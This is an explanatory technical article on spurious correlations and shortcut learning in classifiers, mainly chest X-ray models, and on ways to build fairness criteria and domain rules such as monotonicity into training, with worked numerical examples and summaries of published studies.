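# Fairness constraints and domain rules in model training as a remedy for spurious correlations

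## Spurious correlations, fairness criteria and where a correction can be made

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns to assign cases to categories. It learns from labelled examples, such as chest X-rays marked "pneumonia" or "healthy". Training adjusts the program until its answers match the labels as often as possible, but does not check whether the resulting rule relies on signs of disease or on some other pattern in the collection. Fairness constraints and domain rules are requirements that developers add to training to exclude some of those other patterns.

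Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, built a case of this kind from CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They left out many images of healthy women, so that 30% of the remaining patients had pneumonia, 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. Classifying every woman as having pneumonia and every man as healthy is right for about 90% of these patients, but for only half where sex and pneumonia are unrelated and 10% where the proportions are reversed. An ordinary network trained on these images learned to rely on sex, and its performance fell on test patients among whom the link was weaker or reversed.

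The link between sex and pneumonia in these images is a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not where people will use the model. It becomes a *shortcut* when a trained model relies on it to make predictions. The harm appears under *distribution shift*, when the data the model is used on differ from the data it was trained on.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines spurious correlations more widely, as any correlation between the label and a feature irrelevant to the intended task, even one that holds everywhere. For example, waterbirds do appear against water more often than landbirds do, but the correlation is spurious under this definition because the background doesn't determine the type of bird. The narrower definition suits medicine better because some correlations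 with age or sex are stable and useful. Older adults generally have a higher risk of pneumonia, and Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues point out in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) that a model may perform better for having learned this.

### Why training rewards the shortcut

Unconstrained training minimises only average prediction error. Take 1,000 patients in the proportions above: 270 women with pneumonia, 70 healthy women, 30 men with pneumonia and 630 healthy men. Suppose a woman and a man both have ambiguous images, in which the lungs have an appearance equally common among the sick and the healthy. Pneumonia affects 79% of the 340 women and 4.5% of the 660 men, so the classifier with the lowest average error predicts "pneumonia" for the woman and "healthy" for the man. If 30% of each sex had the disease, "healthy" would be the better prediction for both.

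By the same arithmetic, the man gets the answer "pneumonia" only if his lungs show signs more than 21 times as common among the sick as among the healthy. For the woman, signs about a quarter as common among the sick as among the healthy are enough. Without the link between sex and disease, the threshold would be 2.3 times for both. Collecting more images in the same way would not help, because the rule that treats the two patients differently is the most accurate one for data of this kind.

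Networks can also rely on a shortcut more than these odds justify, because the shortcut may be easier to learn or less noisy than the signs of disease. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, over-parameterised networks, which are large enough to fit their training data perfectly, are even more susceptible because they may memorise the few exceptions to the shortcut instead of learning from them.

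Jabbour and colleagues measured the harm from a spurious correlation in an extreme case, where sex and diagnosis were perfectly linked in the training data and unrelated in the test data. They used the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For pneumonia on CheXpert, the AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a network trained on a similar number of images without the link. On MIMIC-CXR, another public collection, the figures were 0.53 and 0.78. Few real collections contain such a perfect link, so these results are close to the worst case.

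Newer models and other kinds of scan show the same weakness. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) reports shortcuts based on sex and race in networks that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, again after researchers deliberately skewed the training data. Shortcuts can also involve features other than personal characteristics. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues tested six models derived from CLIP, a system that learns to match images with text, in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025). All six were worse at recognising a collapsed lung when the image showed no chest drain. Chest drains are used to treat collapsed lungs, so a model that relies on them does best on patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed.

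### Hiding the sensitive attribute

A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not improperly depend. A model can sometimes infer it even when it is left out of the inputs. In the pneumonia case, the network received only an X-ray, but an X-ray reveals the patient's sex. Jabbour and colleagues trained networks to predict sex from X-rays and reached an AUROC of 0.96 on a cohort from one hospital and 1.00 on both public collections. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) fitted simple linear classifiers to the outputs of three unaltered, ready-made image encoders (one general-purpose, one biomedical and one specific to radiology). On CheXpert, the classifiers predicted sex with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.98 and 1.00.

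Tabular data leaks information in the same way. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute this to "redundant encodings", other features from which a model can infer the missing one. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of a browsing history, in which each visited site provides only slight evidence of the user's gender. Combining such weak evidence quickly improves accuracy. A feature whose average differs between two equally large groups by a tenth of a standard deviation identifies the group correctly 52% of the time. A hundred independent features of that strength do so 69% of the time, and a thousand do so 94% of the time.

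Removing the attribute from an image works only partly. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs before training a diagnostic network, then measured how well a second classifier could recover race from the network's internal features. Cropping lowered the AUROC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 on an outside collection, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance, but did not lower it on held-out images from the training collection. They also caution that race may be recoverable from a network's features even if the network does not use it in its diagnoses. Changing the link between attribute and disease, as Makar and D'Amour did, and checking whether performance drops gives better evidence of a shortcut.

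### Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds

If hiding the attribute fails, a developer can use it during training or afterwards to check how predictions differ between groups. Suppose Y is the true label (1 for pneumonia), Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the model flags as ill. The three most common criteria each require a share of this kind to be equal for every pair of groups a and b.

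*Demographic parity*, which some papers call independence, requires that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

*Equal opportunity* requires that the model recognise truly positive cases at the same rate in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

*Equalised odds*, or separation, requires that predictions not depend on the group once the true label is given. For yes-or-no predictions this adds equal rates of false alarm to equal opportunity:

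P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

An invented hospital with 200 patients shows how the three come apart.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with pneumonia | 40 | 20 |
| Patients with pneumonia whom the model flags | 32 | 16 |
| Healthy patients | 60 | 80 |
| Healthy patients whom the model flags | 12 | 8 |

The model finds 32 of 40 ill women and 16 of 20 ill men. Both rates are 80%, so equal opportunity holds. It wrongly flags 12 of 60 healthy women (20%) but only 8 of 80 healthy men (10%), so equalised odds fails. It flags 44% of all women and 24% of all men, so demographic parity also fails. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) likens demographic parity to a stricter form of the American "four-fifths rule" for hiring, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's;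 here the men's rate is 55% of the women's.

Demographic parity and equalised odds generally conflict when groups differ in their share of positive cases. Suppose a model for detecting a disease satisfies equalised odds, so that in every group it flags a share t of the ill and a share f of the healthy. In a group where a share p is ill, it flags a share f + (t − f)p of all members. Demographic parity requires this share to be the same in every group, but it changes with p unless t = f. In that case the model flags the ill and the healthy equally often, so its predictions carry no information about the disease.

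Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity, objected to demographic parity for two reasons. First, it rules out even a perfect model whenever the outcome is more common in one group. In this example, a perfect model would flag 40% of women and 20% of men. Second, it lets a decision-maker select carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as the selection rates match. This can happen unintentionally when there is little training data for one group. Equalised odds always permits the perfect model. Its critics reply that when the groups differ, an imperfect model with the lowest possible error usually has unequal error rates, so enforcing equality gives some group worse predictions than it could have had. *Classification* responds that unequal error rates show who is harmed by the model's mistakes, and that publishing them gives the model's owner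 a reason to collect better data.

### Faults in the training data

Equal opportunity and equalised odds both treat the recorded label as the truth, so they inherit any faults in it. Later evidence concerns three of these faults, which call for different remedies.

When a dataset contains too few examples of a group, mistakes about its members barely affect average error. If they make up 5% of the cases, a model can be wrong about 40% of them and lose only two percentage points of accuracy overall. Having few examples also makes performance on the group harder to measure. Only 9% of the patients in Jabbour and colleagues' hospital cohort had a pacemaker. When the researchers made pacemakers correlate with heart failure in the training data, they saw no loss of performance, but with so few cases the error bars were too large to rule one out. Adding more examples of the group fixes both problems.

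Labels may also be wrong more often for one group than for another. Suppose that doctors at the invented hospital had missed pneumonia in 10 of the 40 ill women and recorded them as healthy, and that the model flags eight of the ten. An auditor working from the records would count 20 false alarms among the 70 women recorded as healthy, a rate of 29%. Eight of those alarms are correct diagnoses, so the true rate is 12 in 60, or 20%. Enforcing equalised odds on these records would push the model towards missing the same women the doctors missed. Adding more records from the same doctors would repeat the labelling error.

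In other cases annotators disagree, and nobody can say who is wrong. At least two clinicians scored each patient in the hospital cohort from 1 (diagnosis very likely) to 4 (very unlikely), and the researchers averaged the scores and set the label with a cutoff of 2.5. A patient with scores of 2 and 2 therefore gets the same label as a patient with scores of 1 and 3, though only the first pair of clinicians agreed. Uncertain labels raise a similar problem in the public collections. For CheXpert, Jabbour and colleagues counted "uncertain" as positive, Askari and Golnari masked such labels, and Makar and D'Amour kept only patients whose relevant labels had been assigned with confidence, so the three studies used different ground truth from the same collection. Collecting more opinions helps measure this kind of fault more precisely but does not remove it.

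### Data, training or finished model

A developer can try to correct a shortcut at three points, the earliest of which is the data. Jabbour and colleagues built comparison sets by subsampling, which meant dropping images until the attribute and the diagnosis were unrelated. Applied to the 1,000 patients above, this would mean keeping all 30 men with pneumonia and all 70 healthy women, and matching them with 30 women with pneumonia and 70 healthy men. This would remove the link between sex and pneumonia but discard 800 of the 1,000 images.

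A correction can also be made during training. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* expresses demographic parity as a set of equations, one per group, each requiring the group's rate of positive predictions to equal the overall rate. It then describes how to find an accurate classifier that satisfies them. Such a requirement is a *training-time constraint*, a condition beyond fitting the data that a model must meet, exactly or approximately, while it learns. Developers often impose it through a *penalty*, a term in the training loss that grows the more the model violates the condition.

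The last point at which a correction can be made is the finished model. Hardt and colleagues keep the model's scores unchanged and choose a separate cut-off for each group, so a score of 0.6 might count as positive for a man and negative for a woman. This is a *post-hoc correction*, a change to a model's outputs or decision thresholds without retraining. It needs only the score and the patient's group.

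A training-time constraint can express a fairness criterion or a domain rule. A fairness criterion specifies what outcomes should look like. A *domain rule* describes how inputs, outputs or recorded labels are related, based on what people already know from outside the data. Makar and D'Amour rely on a domain rule when they assume that pneumonia looks much the same on a man's X-ray as on a woman's. They note that the corresponding claim about age and heart disease would be false, since an electrocardiogram shows the same condition very differently in a child and an adult. Evidence can refute assumptions like these, but it can't refute demographic parity, which is a choice about how to treat people. A model can also meet one kind of requirement without meeting the other. One that flags patients by coin toss satisfies all three fairness criteria without using any information about the lungs,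 and one that uses only signs of disease in the lungs will fail demographic parity wherever pneumonia is more common in one sex.

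## How a fairness criterion is built into training

Most modern classifiers learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates which small change to the model's parameters would most reduce the average error, and makes that change. To build in a fairness criterion, a developer has to make differences between groups affect these steps too. Every method below requires group labels for at least some training examples, but none requires a person's group once the model is in use, unlike post-hoc correction with separate cut-offs for each group.

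### A penalty on the gap between groups

The simplest method adds the gap to the training loss. For demographic parity, the program minimises

average error + ρ × |share of group a predicted positive − share of group b predicted positive|

For equal opportunity, the shares cover only the truly positive cases. The developer chooses the weight ρ. Setting it to zero gives unconstrained training, and larger values generally narrow the gap but cause more mistakes.

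Gradient descent can't use this formula as it stands, because the shares are counts of decisions. In the invented hospital, the model flags 44 of 100 women and 24 of 100 men. A tiny change to the parameters moves every patient's score a little, but usually no score crosses the cut-off, so the gap stays at exactly 20 points and the penalty's gradient is zero. Developers therefore replace each yes-or-no decision with a smooth function of t, the distance between the score and the cut-off. Options include t itself and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

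The smooth substitute can be small when the true gap is large. Suppose each group has ten applicants. In group a, nine score 1 point above the cut-off and one scores 9 points below it. In group b, nine score 1 point below and one scores 9 points above.

| What the penalty averages | Group a | Group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Distance from the cut-off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
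| Sigmoid | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Sigmoid ten times as steep | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

A penalty on the average signed distance from the decision boundary can be zero even when the model accepts 90% of one group and 10% of the other. With ten people in each group, this happens when one extreme score in each group cancels out the other nine.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed this weakness in trained models. A flexible model can satisfy the linear substitute by changing a few scores by a large amount, which barely affects its accuracy or the true gap. On Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, tightening the limit on the substitute reduced the true gap for simpler models but had no effect on it for complex ones. Adding a constant to every score can also change who is accepted without changing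 the linear substitute, because the constant cancels in the difference between the averages.

Their own remedy is to keep an imperfect substitute but choose its weight by measuring the true gap. They train one model with a weight that leaves group a ahead and another with a weight that puts group b ahead, then repeatedly halve the interval between the two weights. They prove that under certain conditions the true gap changes continuously with the weight, so some weight between the two makes it zero. The proof requires a training problem with a single best solution, so it does not cover ordinary deep networks.

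A steeper curve addresses the problem more directly. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, found that 7.6% of the people in the Adult test set had scores unusually far from the cut-off, nearly all on the positive side. Substitutes without an upper limit give these people a very large influence, whereas a sigmoid limits each person's contribution to between 0 and 1. In experiments on three datasets, a sigmoid with adjustable steepness left smaller true gaps than the unlimited substitutes did. However, a very steep curve is nearly as flat as the original count away from the cut-off. At a distance of 1, the ordinary sigmoid has a slope of about 0.2 and one ten times as steep has a slope of about 0.0005, so with the steeper curve gradient descent gets almost no signal from an applicant at that distance.

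### Hard constraints

The weight ρ has no natural unit, so a developer who wants one group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the other's can't tell in advance which weight will achieve that and has to train several models to find out. With a hard constraint, the developer sets the limit directly, and the training program looks for the most accurate model that meets it.

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, combined hard constraints with tight substitutes for the unfairness measure. Their "smoothed step" is a ramp with its two corners rounded off. The ramp is 0 well below the cut-off, 1 well above it and a straight line in between. At each training step, the program approximates the constraint with a linear function of the parameters and picks the best update that satisfies this approximation.

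The substitute is reliable if it is close to 0 or 1 for everyone. If each person's value lies within γ of the actual decision, each group's average lies within γ of its true rate, so the true gap can exceed the substitute gap by at most 2γ. With a substitute gap of 1 percentage point and γ = 0.02, the true gap is at most 5 points. But this condition depends on the trained model, and once that model exists, its decisions can be counted directly. A tight substitute is therefore useful in practice because it steers training towards the right target.

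Khatti and colleagues trained networks on Adult and on Law School, a dataset used to predict who will pass the American bar exam, and required various ratios between the groups' selection rates. The models fell well short of the required ratio with an ordinary sigmoid but met it almost exactly with either substitute made 50 times as steep. The steepness did not make training harder in these experiments, although the flat slopes might suggest it would. Penalties were less predictable, and on Law School a heavier penalty sometimes left a larger gap. These results are for the training data, but Khatti and colleagues report similar ones for test data. Training took longer with the smoothed step, the tighter substitute. A run on Adult took 380 minutes on a laptop, compared with 149 for the linear substitute.

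A model can meet a hard constraint and still be useless, so its accuracy also needs checking. When Khatti and colleagues imposed the 80% ratio on Adult, accuracy was 81.4%. When they added a second ratio constraint, it fell to 75.7%. Predicting a low income for everyone is right 75.6% of the time, and the network's separate accuracies for men and women were also within 0.2 points of what that rule would give. The network had probably come close to predicting a low income for everyone, which satisfies any limit on the ratio. Lohaus and colleagues got the same result on Adult when they required exact demographic parity. This outcome is avoidable on Adult, since *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* reports large reductions in the gap there with little loss of accuracy.

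Another way to avoid counting decisions is to constrain the groups' average training losses, which are already smooth. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, predicting income from census data for Oklahoma with race as the sensitive attribute. One of their algorithms shrinks the difference in loss whenever it exceeds a tolerance, and otherwise reduces the prediction error. Of the methods they compared, it satisfied the constraint best on the training data. On test data, however, it departed further from equalised odds than unconstrained training did, scoring 0.168 against 0.155 on a measure where 0 is perfect. An algorithm based on the Lagrangian, described below, reached 0.108, but its error rate was 22.3%, up from 20.9%. Equal losses are therefore another substitute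 that does not guarantee equal decisions. Kliachkin and colleagues also point out that no existing algorithm has been proven to solve constrained problems of this kind for deep networks in general.

The gap is also hard to estimate for small groups, because training programs usually estimate it from a small batch of examples at a time. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a batch of 100 contains about five of its members, so a single decision changes the group's acceptance rate by about 20 percentage points. Both Khatti and colleagues and Kliachkin and colleagues deal with this by drawing a fixed number of examples from each group.

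### The constrained problem as a game

The constrained problem is to find the classifier h with the lowest error whose gap is no larger than a tolerance ε:

minimise error(h) subject to gap(h) ≤ ε

Its *Lagrangian* combines the two parts into one expression:

L(h, λ) = error(h) + λ × (gap(h) − ε), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed multiplier λ, this is just a penalty. Here, though, the developer sets ε, which has a plain meaning, and the training program finds λ through a game between two procedures. One, the learner, chooses h to minimize L, and the other chooses λ to maximize it. While the gap exceeds ε, a higher λ makes L larger, so λ rises and violations add more to L. Once the gap is below ε, λ falls. At an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its choice, the learner has the lowest error that the constraint allows.

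Suppose each of two groups has 100 applicants, with 60 qualified in the advantaged group and 40 in the disadvantaged one. An accurate model accepts exactly the qualified applicants, so the groups' acceptance rates differ by 20 percentage points. Each mistake adds 1/200, or 0.005, to the average error. With ε set to zero, accepting one more member of the disadvantaged group narrows the gap by 0.01 and lowers the fairness penalty by 0.01λ. Accepting one more member of the advantaged group raises the penalty by the same amount.

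| Applicant | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged, qualified | −0.01λ | 0.005 |
| Disadvantaged, unqualified | 0.005 − 0.01λ | 0 |
| Advantaged, qualified | 0.01λ | 0.005 |
| Advantaged, unqualified | 0.005 + 0.01λ | 0 |

At λ = 0.3, accepting an unqualified member of the disadvantaged group still raises the loss by 0.002, so the learner rejects them. At 0.49, it raises the loss by only 0.0001. At 0.5, the reward cancels the penalty for the mistake, so accepting and rejecting them give the same loss. Accepting a qualified member of the advantaged group now also adds as much to the loss as wrongly rejecting them. Just above 0.5, the learner minimizes the loss by accepting all 100 members of the disadvantaged group and no one from the advantaged group. The gap jumps from 20 points in one direction to 100 points in the other.

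A mixture of the two classifiers satisfies the constraint, although neither does alone. If the program uses the accurate classifier for five-sixths of the applicants, chosen at random, and the extreme one for the rest, it accepts half of each group on average, with an error rate of 10%. No rule with equal acceptance rates can have a lower error rate here, because closing a gap of 20 points requires at least 20 mistakes among 200 people. A fixed rule could match this rate only if some feature distinguished the right 20 people from the others.

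In practice the learner has only an estimate of the probability that each person is qualified. Under the same losses, it should accept a member of the disadvantaged group if this probability is above 0.5 − λ, and a member of the advantaged group if it is above 0.5 + λ. The cut-offs are 40% and 60% at λ = 0.1, and 1% and 99% at λ = 0.49. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (2023) describes a similar shift for a penalty on unequal false-alarm rates, which can make "no" the better decision for someone whose probability is slightly above one half.

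These cut-offs apply when the model receives the group as an input. Otherwise, it can still infer the group from other features. If an applicant's features give a probability q of belonging to the disadvantaged group, the best cut-off is 0.5 − λ(2q − 1). At λ = 0.3, an applicant with q = 0.9 faces a cut-off of 26% and one with q = 0.1 faces a cut-off of 74%. A demographic-parity constraint can therefore reward a model for detecting the sensitive attribute, which is a problem if the constraint was meant to stop the model from relying on it.

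### The reductions method

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* turns this game into a series of ordinary classification tasks. For a given λ, each training example gets whichever label is cheaper in a cost table like the one above, and a weight equal to the difference between the two costs. At λ = 0.3, the unqualified members of the disadvantaged group keep the label "reject", but their weight falls from 0.005 to 0.002. At λ = 0.6 their label changes to "accept", with a weight of 0.001. (The paper compares each group with the overall rate instead of with the other group, so the turning point of 0.5 in this example corresponds to 1 in its units.)

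The method then repeats four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the weighted examples.
2. Measure how far it violates each constraint.
3. Raise the multipliers of the violated constraints relative to the others.
4. Recompute the labels and weights, and train again.

The result is a randomised classifier, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random each time it makes a prediction. The method works with any learning algorithm that can use weighted examples, including logistic regression and decision trees. The gap doesn't need a smooth substitute, because each acceptance changes it by a fixed amount, though the learning algorithm may still use a smooth loss for its own task.

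Under the paper's assumptions, the randomised classifier's error exceeds the lowest error possible under the constraint by an amount that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. Each group's violation of demographic parity shrinks with the square root of that group's size, so the guarantee is ten times looser for a group with 100 examples than for one with 10,000. The proof also assumes that the learning algorithm finds the best classifier for each weighted task, which cannot be guaranteed for a neural network.

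Randomisation means that two people with identical records can receive different decisions, which may be hard to defend in lending or medicine. The paper's alternative is to train one classifier for each value in a grid of multipliers and keep the one with the best balance of error and fairness gap. For demographic parity with two groups, the grid has one dimension. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity or six for equalised odds, and the search requires too much computation.

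*FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) runs the same game inside a normal training loop. After each batch, it adjusts the multipliers according to the measured gaps and takes one gradient step on the reweighted examples. It keeps a single model at the end. Some weights can become negative, so that a mistake on those examples lowers the weighted loss. This can be necessary because, as the cost table shows, wrongly accepting an unqualified member of the disadvantaged group carries a lower penalty than rejecting them when λ is above 0.5. The reductions method handles the same case by flipping the label. FairGrad is easier to add to an existing system and can handle more than two classes, but it lacks the formal guarantee. Maheshwari and Perrot say that their problem may not have a fair solution, although the method worked well in their experiments.

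### Matching whole distributions

The methods described so far compare groups at one cut-off. If a hospital later moves the cut-off, the gap may return. A stricter approach makes the whole distribution of scores the same in each group, so any cut-off gives equal rates. Matching the distributions across all patients gives demographic parity, while matching them separately among the ill and among the healthy gives equalised odds.

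*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) introduced a simple version, which penalises the correlation between the score and the group. The two groups' score distributions can still differ when the correlation is zero. If two women score 0.2 and 0.8 and two men both score 0.5, the averages are the same and the correlation is zero, yet a cut-off of 0.6 flags half the women and none of the men.

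Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, replaced the correlation with the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of the difference between two samples. They call the general framework MinDiff. The measure relies on a function k that gives the similarity of two scores x and y, for example

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/l²)

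This equals 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 as the scores move apart. The discrepancy is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between members of different groups. For the two women and two men above, with l = 0.1, the discrepancy is 0.5 + 1 − 0 = 1.5. For two groups with identical scores, it is 0.

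The length l determines how large a difference between scores must be to count. With l = 10, all scores between 0 and 1 look alike, and the discrepancy in the example is practically zero. If l is very small, even slight differences produce a large penalty, and accuracy drops. Prost and colleagues got good results with values between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the scores. The developer also has to choose the penalty weight λ, which here stays fixed during training.

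The method was tested on the Adult dataset by matching men's and women's scores among people with the same true label, which targets equal false-alarm rates. Without a penalty, the network was 84.5% accurate, and the false-alarm rates for men and women differed by 12 points. With the maximum mean discrepancy penalty, the difference fell below 1 point while accuracy stayed above 83%. The correlation penalty never brought the difference below 2 points, and accuracy had fallen to about 65% when the difference was smallest.

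If the discrepancy is zero for the whole population, the two distributions are identical. A penalty only makes it small on the training batches, so a developer still has to measure the remaining gap. Only the examples used in the penalty need group labels. Prost and colleagues designed the method for systems in which the group is known for a fraction of the training data.

A developer can apply the same penalty earlier in a network. *Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space* (2024) applies it to the logits, the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities, and reports better results than similar methods on two face image datasets. A developer can also match the two groups' distributions of the internal features from which the network computes its outputs. If these features have the same distribution in both groups, so does everything computed from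 them, including the predictions of a new classifier for another task. Makar and D'Amour's remedy for the pneumonia shortcut is a weighted form of distribution matching.

### Removing the attribute with an adversary

Adversarial training uses a second network, the adversary, to detect differences between the groups. In the pneumonia case, the main network would turn each X-ray into a set of internal features and diagnose pneumonia from them, while the adversary would learn to predict the patient's sex from the same features. Training updates the adversary to predict sex better, and updates the main network to diagnose better and to make the adversary's predictions worse. A weight sets the balance between the main network's two objectives.

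If no adversary could predict sex from the features better than by guessing, the features would carry no information about sex, and the model's diagnoses would satisfy demographic parity. If the adversary also receives the true diagnosis, the target becomes equalised odds, because the features then help the adversary only if they carry information about sex that the true diagnosis does not.

In practice, training shows only that one particular adversary failed to recover the attribute, and a larger network, or one trained for longer, might still succeed. A developer can check this by freezing the features and training a new classifier on them, as Sutariya and Petersen did to measure racial information after cropping X-rays. Training two networks with opposing objectives can also be unstable, which is one reason Prost and colleagues preferred a fixed measure of discrepancy. The weight needs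 careful tuning, and unlike the tolerance ε in a constrained problem, it does not correspond to a particular size of gap. The adversary also needs group labels for its training examples.

### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* instead aims to make the model as good as possible for the group it serves worst. It minimises the highest average loss of any group rather than the average loss over all examples. The training program keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses and takes gradient steps on the weighted total of the group losses.

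For a shortcut, the useful groups are combinations of attribute and label. In the pneumonia case, these are ill women, healthy women, ill men and healthy men. A model that relies only on sex classifies most patients correctly but misclassifies every healthy woman and every ill man, so its *worst-group accuracy*, its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero. Tossing a coin would give 50%. If the four groups had equal weight, sex and pneumonia would no longer be linked in the weighted data, and predicting from sex would be no more accurate than tossing a coin.

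This method needs both the label and the attribute for each training example, and someone has to decide in advance which groups matter. In its pure form, it has no setting for how strongly to enforce fairness. It also does not guarantee equal error rates, because it allows other groups to do much better than the worst-off group if this does not harm that group. With simple models, an algorithm can get provably close to the best achievable result for the worst-off group on the training data. The method can fail with over-parameterised networks, because their training loss is close to zero in every group, so the group weights make little difference.

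The choice of error matters too. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) points out that minimising only the worst group's false-alarm rate is trivial, because a model that always answers "no" never raises a false alarm. The paper instead minimises the overall error while keeping every group's false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. This again leads to a Lagrangian with one multiplier per group, and the limit determines how strict the constraint is.

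Other methods lie between average and worst-group training. *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities* (2025) describes a family in which one parameter controls the emphasis on groups with high losses. On the Adult dataset, raising this parameter tended to bring the groups' accuracies closer together but widened the gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity. A developer who needs to meet either criterion would have to constrain it directly.

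## How a domain rule is built into training

Fairness criteria compare outcomes across groups, but many domain rules concern a single case, such as how the prediction should change when one input changes, or which predictions can be true together. Training usually imposes these rules through a penalty for violations, as it also does with fairness criteria. *Improving Deep Learning Models via Constraint-Based Domain Knowledge* (Borghesi, Baldo and Milano, 2020) calls a rule added this way a soft constraint. Methods differ mainly in how they measure the violation. For example, domain-adapted neural networks penalise predictions that move in the wrong direction when an input rises. ProbLog4Fairness encodes assumptions about how the recorded labels became biased.

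### Shape rules

A shape rule restricts how the prediction may change as one input changes. The most common is *monotonicity*. If z is an exam score, x stands for all the other inputs and f is the model's output, the rule is

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0

For example, a higher exam score must never lower an applicant's predicted chance of admission.

Ordinary networks can break this rule even on simple tasks. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) trained one to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam from only their undergraduate grade average and law-school admission test (LSAT) score. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, the network rated those with a grade average of 2.7 more likely to pass than those with 3.5. The training set had 19,064 examples but few for some combinations of grades and scores,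 where the network probably fitted noise. Its test accuracy was 94.9%, about the same as a model that obeyed the rule, so accuracy did not reveal the problem.

Wang and Gupta built the rule into the model's structure. Their model adds up one curve per input:

f(x) = c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_D(x_D)

Each curve is a chain of straight lines through 20 points, and training adjusts the heights of the points. The curve is monotonic if the heights never fall from left to right. After each gradient step, the training program replaces heights that break this order with the nearest ones that respect it. Heights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, for instance, become 0.2, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.7. The rule then holds for every possible applicant, including those unlike any in the training data.

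Other shape rules need a different condition. Electricity demand falls and then rises as the weather warms, so a developer might require a convex curve, whose slope never decreases. *Sensitivity Direction Learning with Neural Networks Using Domain Knowledge* (2021) handles several shapes with one penalty. For each example, the program varies one input, holds the others fixed, fits a simple curve to the resulting predictions and penalises coefficients outside a chosen range. In a test with rules that deliberately contradicted the data, the median violation fell from about 8,500 to 0.24, and multiplying the penalty weight by ten did not reduce it further (0.27).

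### An ethical principle as a shape rule

Wang and Gupta use monotonicity to express two ethical principles: a model should not penalise people for good attributes, and it should favour the less fortunate when all else is equal. They call these constraints *deontological* because they restrict how a model may treat an individual, whatever the results across a population.

Wang and Gupta tested the first principle on the records of 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan. An unconstrained model predicted a lower risk of default for people five or six months behind on their bills than for people two or three months behind. Only 122 training examples were three or more months overdue, so the averages for that group were noisy. The constraint removed the reversal. Test accuracy was unchanged with two inputs but fell from 82.0% to 80.9% with 24, a drop they attribute to chance.

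For the second principle, they trained models to rank school projects for potential donors and required that, all else equal, a poorer school never score lower than a richer one. The constraint did not hurt ranking performance, and it reduced the largest gap in positive predictions favouring richer schools from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points, though that gap was already small.

The rule only forbids the score from falling when one input is raised and every other input stays the same. It doesn't set a minimum increase in the score, so a model that ignores the input satisfies it. It also doesn't guarantee anything useful about group averages. Suppose a funding model uses only a school's state and whether the school is poor.

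| | Poorer schools funded | Richer schools funded | Share of poorer schools in this state | Share of richer schools in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 60% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| State B | 20% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Both | 28% | 42% | 100% | 100% |

The rule holds in both states, yet richer schools receive funding more often overall because most of them are in the generous state. Wang and Gupta prove that the richer schools' average funding rate can be at most C times the poorer schools' average, where C is the largest ratio between the two groups' shares at any value of the other inputs. Here C is 80/20 = 4, so the limit is 112%, which has no effect because a rate can't exceed 100%. Conversely, a model can satisfy demographic parity while violating monotonicity by any amount.

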